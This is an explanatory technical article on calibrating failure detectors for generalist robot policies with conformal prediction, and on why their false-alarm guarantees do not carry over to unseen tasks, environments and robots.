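# Transferring calibrated failure detectors for generalist robot policies to unseen tasks and environments

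## What does it mean for a robot failure detector to be calibrated?

A failure detector is a program that runs beside a robot's control policy and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task looks likely to fail. At every step it computes a score, and it raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Calibrating the detector means using recorded attempts to choose a threshold that successful attempts seldom pass. This gives a guarantee that the false alarm rate will stay within a percentage the user picks, provided that new attempts resemble the recorded ones. Robots that follow general instructions regularly meet tasks, rooms and objects that are not in the recordings, and much recent research measures how well the guarantee holds in those cases.

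Most of these generalist robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large neural networks. At each step, a VLA receives the current camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs a short sequence of future movements called an action chunk. In the simulations in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), a VLA named π0.5 outputs ten actions at a time, and the robot carries out all ten before the VLA receives new images.

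A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and researchers label each rollout a success or a failure. For example, when Lee and Har had a real robot arm pick up a cup and place it in a box, they counted a rollout as failed if the cup was not in the box after 35 rounds of planning or if the run ended early for safety.

Failures are common, and small changes to the surroundings make them much more common. In Lee and Har's tests, π0.5 succeeded in 95.4% of rollouts on LIBERO-10, a simulated suite of ten long manipulation tasks. Its success rate fell to 11.0% with the objects in new positions, 70.8% with a different visual background, and 66.6% with changes to the objects' colour, texture or size. Other policies fail often even on the original suite, where *FailureSpot* (2026) reports success rates of 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% for three VLAs.

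### From score to alarm

At each step, a detector computes a failure score, and a higher score means that failure looks more likely. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that this score need not be a probability. Their score comes from a small network that takes the VLA's internal activations as input. Lee and Har instead make four slightly altered copies of the policy, feed them the same images as the original, and measure how much the five sets of proposed actions differ. Scores computed in such different ways share no common scale, so a score of 0.7 can't be interpreted without a threshold set for that particular detector.

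The alarm sounds at the first step where the score crosses the threshold. Whether that is soon enough depends on the failure time, which Podolinsky and colleagues define as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene.

Two rates describe how a detector with a fixed threshold performs. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the alarm goes off at any step. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it goes off, and a detection is early if it comes no later than the annotated failure time. Published detection rates are not always comparable, because papers count detections differently. Podolinsky and colleagues emphasize alarms at or before the failure time. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, count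 a failure as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after that time.

A third measure, ROC-AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked failure scores above a randomly picked success, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still have a badly placed threshold. One of the detectors that Lee and Har tested scores each step by its distance from features recorded during successful rollouts. On one suite with altered backgrounds, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.948. But with the threshold carried over from the original backgrounds, its balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that raise no alarm) was only 0.682, where 0.5 is again chance.

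### Deriving the threshold

Because a false alarm at any step of a successful rollout counts, even a small per-step error rate can affect most rollouts. If a detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps were independent, 63% of successful 100-step rollouts would contain at least one false alarm. Real steps are not independent, because each depends on what the robot did before, so the false alarm rate for a whole rollout is even harder to work out from per-step rates. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, gives this dependence as the reason for calibrating on whole rollouts.

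Reducing each rollout to its highest score avoids the problem, because the score crosses a constant threshold at some point in the rollout exactly when the highest score is above it. Agia's detector, STAC, fits this scheme. It measures how much the policy's successive plans for the same future moments differ, and adds up the differences as the rollout proceeds. The differences are non-negative, so the sum never decreases and its final value is also its highest.

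With one number per rollout, the threshold follows from a standard method called split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out for general use. The user picks a target rate α, the largest false-alarm rate that is acceptable, and collects a calibration set of n successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector. The recipe is then:

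1. Record the highest score in each of the n rollouts.
2. Sort these n peaks from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th smallest peak as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

To prove that this works, suppose that nothing distinguishes a new successful rollout from the n calibration rollouts except that it came last. If no two peaks are equal, the new peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest) among all the peaks. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k. Since n + 1 − k of the n + 1 ranks are above k, the chance of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties between peaks can only lower the chance of a false alarm.

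The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how it is distributed. The formula includes an extra 1 because the new rollout is also ranked.

Huang and colleagues calibrated on n = 19 successful rollouts per task with α = 0.05. Since (n + 1)(1 − α) = 20 × 0.95 = 19, k = 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 calibration peaks. A new success triggers the alarm only if its peak is the highest of the 20, which happens with probability 1/20, or exactly 5%. Lee and Har used 50 calibration rollouts for each simulated suite and the same α. Here 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to k = 49, so the threshold is the second-largest peak and the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, about 3.9%. This is below the 5% target because k is rounded up, and the gap is always smaller than 1/(n + 1).

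The same formula shows when there are too few rollouts. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then k is n + 1, but there are only n peaks to choose from. Angelopoulos and Bates set the threshold to infinity in that case. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the detector is useless because it never raises an alarm. A finite threshold needs at least 9 successful calibration rollouts for a target of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

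Robot experiments run into this limit. In Agia's hardware test, a mobile robot pushed a chair, and the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from only 10 successful rollouts. With 10 scores, the lowest false-alarm rate the rank argument can guarantee is 1/11, about 9.1%. STAC then raised one false alarm in 10 successful test rollouts, which is consistent with 9.1%, but 10 rollouts are far too few to confirm it.

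### What the guarantee covers

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a list of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of the list has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, but independence isn't required. For example, if a laboratory picks a lighting level at random each morning and records all the day's rollouts under it, those rollouts are dependent because they share the light, but they are still exchangeable. If someone changes the lamp after the calibration rollouts and before the new one, exchangeability fails.

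For the same reason, calibration rollouts have to be kept out of the detector's training data. A detector may well score rollouts it was trained on differently from new ones, in which case the two sets of scores are no longer comparable.

Given exchangeability, a new successful rollout triggers the alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. Agia notes that it may not hold exactly for a particular set, and the error can be large when the set is small. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the detector using the wrist camera raised 2 false alarms in 80 successful test rollouts, or 2.5%. Both occurred in one task, threading a ring over a post, where the rate was 2 in 20, double the target. This result is consistent with the guarantee, because with 19 calibration and 20 test rollouts, chance alone would produce two or more false alarms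 about a quarter of the time.

The guarantee does not extend to catching failures, because failed rollouts appear nowhere in the derivation. Conformal calibration can therefore limit false alarms even when the score is bad at detecting failures. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed rollouts. The same kind of score computed from a fixed camera, with a threshold set in the same way, gave no false alarms and caught 46.2%. A different score, which measured how uncertain the underlying model was about the fixed camera's view, gave one false alarm in 80 and caught 1.6%. All three kept their overall false-alarm rate within the 5% target, although the last is worthless as a safety device.

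Bounding the rate of missed failures requires failed rollouts as well as successful ones. Podolinsky and colleagues use a procedure called Learn then Test, which checks candidate thresholds against both kinds of calibration rollout. It keeps only thresholds that, at a chosen confidence level, have both a low enough false-alarm rate and a high enough early detection rate. In their benchmark, no threshold passed in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When this happens, the user learns before deployment that the detector cannot meet the requirement.

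The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails, as Podolinsky and colleagues show with Bayes' rule, so a false-alarm rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of alarms are real. If a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 94% of its alarms are real when half of all rollouts fail, but only about 46% are real when one rollout in twenty fails. In the second case, most alarms are false even though the calibration is perfect.

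The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that were absent from calibration, but researchers routinely use calibrated thresholds on them. *FailureSpot* builds its threshold from successful rollouts of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tests it on 350 rollouts of the other seven. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calls this standard practice and treats exchangeability as approximately true on the new tasks, because scores on successful rollouts followed similar curves on the calibration tasks and the new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026), however, says that robotics frequently violates this assumption. Podolinsky and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only empirically on unseen tasks.

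Similar score curves across the tasks researchers have tried are useful information about those tasks, but they put no mathematical bound on the false-alarm rate for a new task. Researchers can only find that rate by running the detector on the new task.

### Four ways in which deployment can differ

"A new environment" can mean several things, and they disturb a detector in different ways.

The task may change. A task is seen if its rollouts were used to train or calibrate the detector and unseen if none were, whether or not the policy trained on it. Some unseen tasks differ more from the seen tasks than others do. Podolinsky and colleagues hold out single tasks in one experiment, new combinations of familiar elements in another, and a whole skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects, in a third.

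The scene may change while the task stays the same. Lee and Har calibrated their real-robot detector on 20 successful rollouts with a green cup and tested it with a black one. The instruction, the arm and the region where the cup could stand stayed the same.

A detector may be calibrated in simulation and then deployed on a real robot. Simulated rollouts are easy to collect, but rendered images and simulated contact differ from real images and contact. Huang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by calibrating in simulation for their two simulated tasks and on the physical robot for their two physical tasks.

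The embodiment may change, meaning the physical robot with its arm, gripper, cameras and action format. This change often comes with others. When Lee and Har moved from simulation to a real arm, they also fine-tuned π0.5 for it and switched to a different action format. The best size for the random alterations to the policy copies fell from 0.6 in simulation to 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3, the ROC-AUC on 30 real rollouts was 0.400, worse than chance. The score therefore had to be retuned before any threshold on it could make sense.

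## How can one detector serve many tasks?

A developer could avoid the problem of unseen tasks by building a new detector for every task. Most earlier failure detectors work this way, according to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025). This is practical for a robot with one job, but people can ask a VLA to do anything they can describe. For their real-robot experiments, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, or 780 rollouts. At that rate, each new task would take another 60 rollouts before anyone could train a detector for it. A detector is also most useful on new tasks, because VLAs fail more often on them. In the evaluations that *SAFE* cites, VLAs succeed in 80–90% of rollouts on familiar tasks and in only 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

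### Unfamiliar situations are not always failures

Some detectors need no recorded failures. Robot policies usually learn from successful demonstrations, so a failing robot should end up in states that the demonstrations don't contain. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a score on successful data alone, which rises as the robot's situation becomes less familiar. The paper's most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise of a standard size. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

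This can go wrong even on a single task. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel that a real two-armed robot had to fold and added a spatula to the scene. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one to wipe up a spill. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of rollouts, but with thresholds from the original scenes, most of the scores performed worse, and in some cases nearly every successful rollout set off the alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes, which were often slow and jerky, should perhaps count as failures. That is a fair defence when the robot handles a towel badly, but it doesn't help when a generalist policy receives a new instruction and carries it out well, which is why Gu and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive for VLAs.

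Newer detectors use unfamiliarity as one piece of evidence among several. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the distance between the VLA's current features and its fine-tuning data with a check on whether successive action chunks agree. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first image and the instruction to predict what kind of change the robot is facing. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of failure from this prediction, features of the actions, and a running average of the VLA's internal features.

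Action-consistency scores are based on the policy's plans, not its surroundings. STAC, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, samples many action chunks each time the policy plans and measures how much successive plans differ. It can't detect failures in which the policy consistently follows a wrong plan, so Agia and colleagues pair it with a vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress. The sampling also slows large models. In tests by Gu and colleagues, drawing ten chunks instead of one made the VLA π0 take 1.5 times as long and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

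### How SAFE computes its score

Gu and colleagues' detector, SAFE, learns from successes and failures on several tasks together. It is based on the idea that a VLA's internal activations reflect how well the current attempt is going, and do so similarly across tasks. If so, a detector can learn the pattern on some tasks and recognise it on others.

SAFE takes these activations from the end of the VLA, but exactly where depends on how the VLA produces actions. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs text. For each token, SAFE takes the vector from the last transformer block, just before the VLA converts it into a token. π0 instead starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions over several steps. For π0, SAFE takes the vectors just before the layer that computes each refinement, which gives one vector for each action in the chunk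 at each refinement step.

The detector needs a single vector per planning step, so SAFE has to reduce the policy's vectors to one. Gu and colleagues tried keeping only the first vector, keeping only the last, and averaging them all. For π0 they also tried joining the first and last end to end, and they chose one method for the actions in the chunk and another, separately, for the refinement steps. They kept the methods that worked best on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks. For the real robot they fixed the choice in advance and averaged π0-FAST's vectors over all tokens, after the final normalisation layer.

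The resulting vector e_t, where t is the time step, goes into one of two small networks. SAFE-MLP uses a two-layer network g that looks at each step separately. A sigmoid function σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running sum:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The score s_t never decreases, and after t steps it is always below t. Training pushes it towards t in failed rollouts, where the loss is the sum of t − s_t over all steps, and towards 0 in successful rollouts, where the loss is the sum of s_t over all steps.

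SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of everything it has received so far. At each step it outputs a score s_t between 0 and 1, which can fall again if the situation improves. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, which adds −log(s_t) for every step of a failed rollout and −log(1 − s_t) for every step of a successful one. Both networks are small to limit overfitting. They typically train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each step.

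Both versions need only one label per rollout, success or failure, and apply it to every step. This makes the data easy to label, but SAFE-MLP ends up learning most from the start of failed rollouts, when usually nothing has gone wrong yet. Each step's output is part of every later score, so the first step of a 100-step rollout counts 100 times in the loss and the last step counts once. This may partly explain why SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step in one simulated experiment. The robot had not had time to make a mistake, so the detector must have been reacting to the starting scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan.

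A running sum also partly measures elapsed time. In the LIBERO simulator, a rollout stops when the robot succeeds but otherwise continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To compare detectors fairly, Gu and colleagues scored every rollout of a task at the time step when the task's shortest rollout ended.

### A threshold that changes over time

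A constant threshold works poorly with a score that grows. If it were 20, SAFE-MLP could not raise an alarm in the first 20 steps no matter what the robot did. SAFE therefore uses functional conformal prediction, a method from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, which treats a rollout's whole score curve as a single data point and builds a band that new curves should stay inside. Xu and colleagues adapted it to failure detection by keeping only the upper edge, and Gu and colleagues follow their recipe:

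1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. Average the scores in group A at each step to get a mean curve μ_t.
3. At each step, find the largest distance between the mean curve and any score in group A, leaving out the most extreme rollouts. This is the local width w_t.
4. For each rollout in group B, compute (s_t − μ_t)/w_t at every step and keep the largest value.
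5. Choose h from these values by the same rank rule as for a constant threshold, counting only the rollouts in group B.
6. Raise an alarm whenever s_t is above μ_t + h × w_t.

(In step 4, Xu and colleagues print the difference as mean minus score, but an upper threshold needs score minus mean.)

For example, suppose h is 1.6. If the mean score is 2 at step 10 with a local width of 0.5, the threshold there is 2.8. If the mean and width have risen to 6 and 1.5 by step 50, the threshold is 8.4. A score of 4 would therefore exceed the threshold at step 10 but not at step 50.

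The false-alarm guarantee for constant thresholds also holds here, because step 4 again reduces each rollout to one number. Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove this guarantee for whole curves drawn from the same distribution.

A varying threshold needs more data than a constant one because only group B counts towards the guarantee. A 5% target requires at least 19 successes in group B, plus enough in group A to estimate the mean curve reasonably well. Xu and colleagues had as few as 12 rollouts in group B for some real-robot tests at this target. With 12, the rank argument can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/13, or about 7.7%.

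Xu and colleagues also tested what the varying threshold adds by giving one to STAC, which normally has a constant threshold. STAC then raised its alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings, but its accuracy improved in only five and got worse in the other three. On the task of placing a square nut on a peg, where a successful rollout takes about 151 steps, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352.

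SAFE computes one band from the successes of all seen tasks and applies it unchanged to unseen tasks. In the LIBERO-10 experiments, seven of the ten tasks were seen, with 50 rollouts each. Gu and colleagues trained on 210 of these 350 rollouts and calibrated on the successes among the other 140. They had also used those 140 to choose the detector's settings, so its scores may look slightly better on them than on new rollouts, even for seen tasks.

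### Do failures look alike across tasks?

The main visual evidence for a shared failure signal comes from π0-FAST on LIBERO-10. Gu and colleagues plotted the policy's internal features with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that similar points are close together. Although t-SNE did not use information about which rollouts had failed, features from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, which Gu and colleagues call the "failure zone". In one example, the features stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. Features from a successful rollout stayed outside throughout.

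Gu and colleagues conclude that VLAs contain general, high-level knowledge about success and failure. But in their appendix they also link the zone to the way π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO, which is by making unstable movements that take the arm into strange positions and out of the camera's view. The VLA may represent a scene with the arm missing in much the same way whatever the task was. If the zone mainly reflects this, a detector trained on it will recognise failures on a new task only when the policy fails there in the same way.

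Results for other policies and robots support this more cautious reading. π0 also has a failure zone on LIBERO, but OpenVLA doesn't. OpenVLA's failures form many small clusters spread across the map, and it tends to freeze or shake mid-task. *FailureSpot* similarly reports that OpenVLA often stalls, π0-FAST often swings its arm excessively, and π0 tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps. How failures appear in a policy's internal features seems to depend heavily on the policy.

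A detector can still work when failures from different tasks don't fall in a single zone of the feature space. SAFE-MLP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.73 on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, so the features must contain some signal shared across tasks that the two-dimensional map doesn't show.

Failures were harder to detect on the real robot, a Franka arm running π0-FAST. Successes and failures overlapped on the map with no clear separation, and the best ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was only 0.64. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on the 13 real tasks, which range from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, are too varied to share a pattern. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other differences between the simulator and the real robot.

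### Which steps should count as failure?

Labelling every step of a failed rollout as a failure creates noise. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* gives the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and then fails to place it in a bowl. The detector learns to treat the correct grasp as a failure too. If the training tasks differ in how often they fail, it might also learn to recognise the tasks, which would not help on a new task. *Hide-and-Seek* keeps the whole-rollout labels, which are easy to collect, but changes the loss so that the detector learns to contrast the most suspicious moment of a failed rollout with successful rollouts, and the later part of the failed rollout with its earlier part.

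*FailureSpot* instead gets better labels in two stages. The first stage needs no human labels and uses three measurements of the policy's actions:

- how far the unexecuted part of the last action chunk is from the start of the new one
- the average size of all the actions in the chunk
- the average size of the actions that the robot actually carries out

The method smooths these over time, combines them and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A small network then learns to predict this number from the VLA's internal features. In the second stage, people label individual steps in only the 15% of rollouts where the network is least certain. They mark steps as failing from the point where the robot clearly goes off course, and as normal again if it recovers. After fine-tuning on these labels, the detector gets the same kind of time-varying threshold as SAFE.

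The action measurements are not enough by themselves for transfer, even though they don't refer to any particular task. On unseen tasks with π0, a network trained only on them ranked individual steps worse than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.31 for the MLP version and 0.42 for the LSTM version. A likely cause is that π0 tends to repeat failed grasps, so successive plans agree closely while the robot repeats the same useless movement. Adding human labels for the most uncertain rollouts raised the ROC-AUC to 0.91 for the MLP and 0.84 for the LSTM, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 when the labelled rollouts were chosen at random.

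Podolinsky and colleagues want their detector, VLA-TuG, to predict failures before they happen. They argue that training on steps after a failure teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened. They therefore label every step up to the failure time as failing and leave out later steps. Gemini, an AI model, finds the failure times from videos for about one cent per failed rollout.

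VLA-TuG takes its input from the VLA's vision-language backbone instead of its action output. At each step, it averages the features separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector. An LSTM the same size as SAFE's processes these vectors and feeds three outputs. The first gives the failure score, the second predicts the type of failure, and the third learns to match a text description of what the robot is doing. The last two had no consistent effect on how well it detected failures. VLA-TuG uses a constant threshold, which suits a score that stays between 0 and 1.

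To test the labelling separately, Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with four labelling schemes. The table gives the share of failures on unseen tasks that each version caught by the time of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The first three results columns are for a VLA named GR00T on LIBERO-X, a larger simulated suite.

| Steps labelled as failing in a failed rollout | New tasks | New combinations | New skills | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T |
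|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the failure, later steps left out (VLA-TuG) | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the failure, later steps left out | 39.9% | 36.6% | 25.5% | 45.4% | 39.5% |
| All steps (as in SAFE) | 38.4% | 31.3% | 21.6% | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| From 2.4 seconds before the failure to the end | 31.3% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 50.2% | 41.8% |

On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's labels matter more as the unseen tasks become less like the seen ones. Compared with SAFE's labels, they make little difference on single new tasks but nearly double early detection on entirely new skills. The evidence on LIBERO-10 is weak, because SAFE's labels did better with π0.5 and VLA-TuG's result there varied by about 21 percentage points between splits.

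*FailureSpot* labels the steps before a mistake as normal and those after it as failing, while VLA-TuG labels the steps before the mistake as failing and discards the rest. The bottom row of the table is closest to *FailureSpot*'s scheme, and it did worst on LIBERO-X. But alarms after the failure time earn no credit in the table, which favours detectors that learn from the steps before it. *FailureSpot*'s step-by-step evaluation has the opposite bias, because it penalises high scores before the mistake. VLA-TuG predicts whether the robot is going to fail, while *FailureSpot* detects whether it is failing now, and neither set of results settles which labels transfer better in general.

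## Why does the false-alarm guarantee not carry over to a new task?

The proof of the false-alarm guarantee requires the highest score of a new successful rollout to be equally likely to take any rank among the highest scores of the calibration rollouts. On a new task, this can hold only if the highest scores of successful rollouts follow the same distribution as on the calibration tasks. That is unlikely because successful behaviour can produce higher scores on one task than on another, the detector has usually been trained on the calibration tasks but not on the new one, and the new task may take longer.

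### A normal score depends on the task

STAC, for example, adds up how much the policy's successive plans differ. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that STAC tends to register high uncertainty when the policy chooses among several valid options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. A task with many such choices should therefore produce higher totals than a task with few, even if every rollout succeeds. The problem is more obvious for scores that measure unfamiliarity, because a new task usually brings new images.

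FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues propose, raises an alarm only when two scores are above their thresholds at the same time. One measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are, and the other measures how uncertain the policy's recent actions are. If everything about a new task looks unfamiliar, the first score is always above its threshold, so FIPER raises an alarm whenever the second score is above its own. The false-alarm rate then depends only on how uncertain the policy's actions are in successful rollouts of the new task, compared with the calibration rollouts.

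Much smaller changes can also break exchangeability. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour tend to shift the data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment even when the task stays the same.

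### Good ranking can hide bad calibration

A shift in scores can raise the false-alarm rate well above its target. Suppose the peak scores of successful calibration rollouts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there are enough rollouts to place the threshold almost exactly. For a target rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.28. If the peak scores on a new task follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.5, the threshold is only 0.78 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 22% of successful rollouts raise a false alarm. If the shift is 1, about 39% do.

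Now suppose that the peaks of failed rollouts have a mean of 2 on the calibration tasks and the same spread as the peaks of successful ones, and that the new task shifts both by the same amount. The threshold stays at 1.28.

| Shift of all peaks on the new task | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | ROC-AUC on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 39% | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 4% | 59% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 10% | 76% | 0.92 |
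| +0.5 | 22% | 89% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 39% | 96% | 0.92 |

Adding the same number to every score leaves ROC-AUC unchanged because it depends only on how failures rank against successes. A detector can therefore rank rollouts equally well on old and new tasks while its false-alarm rate quadruples. Combining the tasks in a single ROC-AUC hardly reveals the problem. With equal numbers of rollouts from an unshifted task and a task whose scores are shifted by 1, the combined ROC-AUC is 0.90, which looks like a slight loss of accuracy.

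Ranking can also get worse while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. This happens when failures on a new task score lower but successes score the same as before, so ROC-AUC falls and the detector misses more failures. Testing whether a detector transfers therefore requires measuring its ranking and its calibration separately.

As the upper rows of the table show, when all the scores shift down on a new task, the detector raises fewer alarms of any kind, so it raises fewer false alarms but also misses more failures. A user who checks only the false-alarm rate would wrongly conclude that the calibration had transferred safely.

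Agia found that false-alarm rates could rise or fall after a change to a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box. He calibrated several detectors on 50 successful rollouts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and then changed the dimensions of the box, which is a milder change than a new task. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with the calibration rollouts raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful rollouts with the original boxes, but in every successful rollout with the new ones. A fourth detector measured how much the policy's sampled actions varied, and its false-alarm rate fell from 6% to zero. It caught only 33% of failures with the original boxes and 28% with the new ones.

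Comparing average scores isn't enough to predict the drift in the false-alarm rate. In the normal example, if the mean of the successful peaks stays at 0 but their standard deviation rises to 1.5, the false-alarm rate doubles to about 20%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar change in spread to show that, without further assumptions, no one can know in advance whether the error rate will be above or below the target.

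### A bound that is hard to use

The difference between the two distributions of peak scores limits how far the false-alarm rate can move. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance, d, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

A peak above the threshold h is one such event. For any h, therefore:

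P(new peak > h) ≤ P(old peak > h) + d

Here both peaks come from successful rollouts, the old one from the calibration tasks and the new one from the new task. The calibration rollouts determine h, and the first term on the right is at most α on average over all possible calibration sets. The false-alarm rate on the new task is therefore at most α + d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same bound for conformal prediction in general. In the normal example, d is about 0.20 for a shift of 0.5 and 0.38 for a shift of 1, so the bounds are 30% and 48%, while the actual rates are 22% and 39%.

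Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also covers calibration rollouts that come from different distributions or depend on one another. They swap the new rollout with each of the n calibration rollouts and measure the distance between the joint distributions of all the scores before and after each swap. The false-alarm rate can exceed α by at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. If the rollouts are independent and the calibration rollouts share one distribution, each distance is at most 2d − d². The general bound can therefore be almost twice as loose as the simple one when d is small.

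Barber and colleagues stress that the distance that matters is the one between the scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. A robot's camera images from a new task may have nothing in common with the calibration images, in which case their total variation distance is 1 and any bound based on that distance is worthless. But if the score ignores the differences between the images, the peak scores can still have nearly the same distribution. For its false-alarm rate to transfer, a detector has to give successful rollouts similar scores even when they look completely different.

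A smaller distance can replace the total variation distance in the bound, because a false alarm depends only on whether the peak is above a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is based only on events of this kind, so it is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to derive bounds that are generally tighter than those of Barber and colleagues.

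These bounds are of little use before deployment because they all depend on the scores of successful rollouts on the new task. To estimate those scores, a user has to run the policy on the new task and collect successes, and could then count the false alarms directly. Even with such rollouts, the total variation distance is hard to estimate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls this impractical unless the densities of both distributions are known. For example, two sets of 20 peaks will usually have no exact value in common, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even if they come from the same distribution.

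Barber and colleagues write that if the new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They leave open whether a test could show that the guarantee is likely to fail for a particular dataset. Agia makes a similar point about robots, writing that STAC's calibration can't rule out false alarms on successful rollouts in unfamiliar conditions, and that doing so would require either data on failures or assumptions about those conditions.

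Failure data from the old tasks would not be enough to extend the guarantee, since Learn then Test uses such data and still has no formal guarantee on unseen tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that reweighting the calibration data gives an exact correction, but this requires knowing how much more or less likely each outcome is under the new conditions.

### The detector already knows the calibration tasks

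Even if successful behaviour were equally smooth on every task, the usual way of splitting the data could still make scores differ between the calibration rollouts and rollouts from an unseen task. SAFE calibrates on rollouts the detector did not train on, but they come from the same tasks as its training rollouts.

One of the simpler detectors that Gu and colleagues compare with SAFE shows why this matters. It stores the VLA's internal features from all the training rollouts. At each step, its score is the distance from the current features to the nearest stored features from successful rollouts, minus the distance to the nearest ones from failed rollouts.

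Suppose a new success on a seen task is at a distance of 2 from that task's stored successes and 6 from its stored failures, for a score of 2 − 6 = −4. A success on an unseen task has no close match of either kind, so its distances might be 9 and 9.5, for a score of −0.5. A threshold of −1 would suit the seen task well but raise a false alarm on the unseen one. SAFE's neural networks could have the same problem, though it would be harder to see, if they partly memorise what success looks like on each training task.

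On the real robot, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC was 0.87 on fresh rollouts of seen tasks and 0.64 on unseen tasks, which suggests that familiarity with the task matters. Gu and colleagues averaged these figures over five random splits of the tasks, so it is less likely that the unseen tasks were simply harder. ROC-AUC measures ranking, so these figures don't show how much the false-alarm rate changed, but they show that the scores separate failures from successes less well on unseen tasks.

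Reusing the calibration rollouts to choose SAFE's settings may add a smaller bias by leaving the threshold slightly too low. For SAFE-MLP, Gu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings on the real robot and up to 192 in simulation, and kept the one with the highest ROC-AUC on those rollouts.

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this second problem by splitting the rollouts of seen tasks four ways: 65% for training, 15% for choosing which version of the network to keep, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing. Their guarantee therefore applies to new rollouts of the seen tasks. But the calibration rollouts still come from the training tasks, so the split does not make scores on unseen tasks comparable.

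*FailureSpot* has the same weakness, and its data are less varied. It holds out 20 rollouts from each of its three seen tasks, so at most 60 successes have to represent everything else the robot might do.

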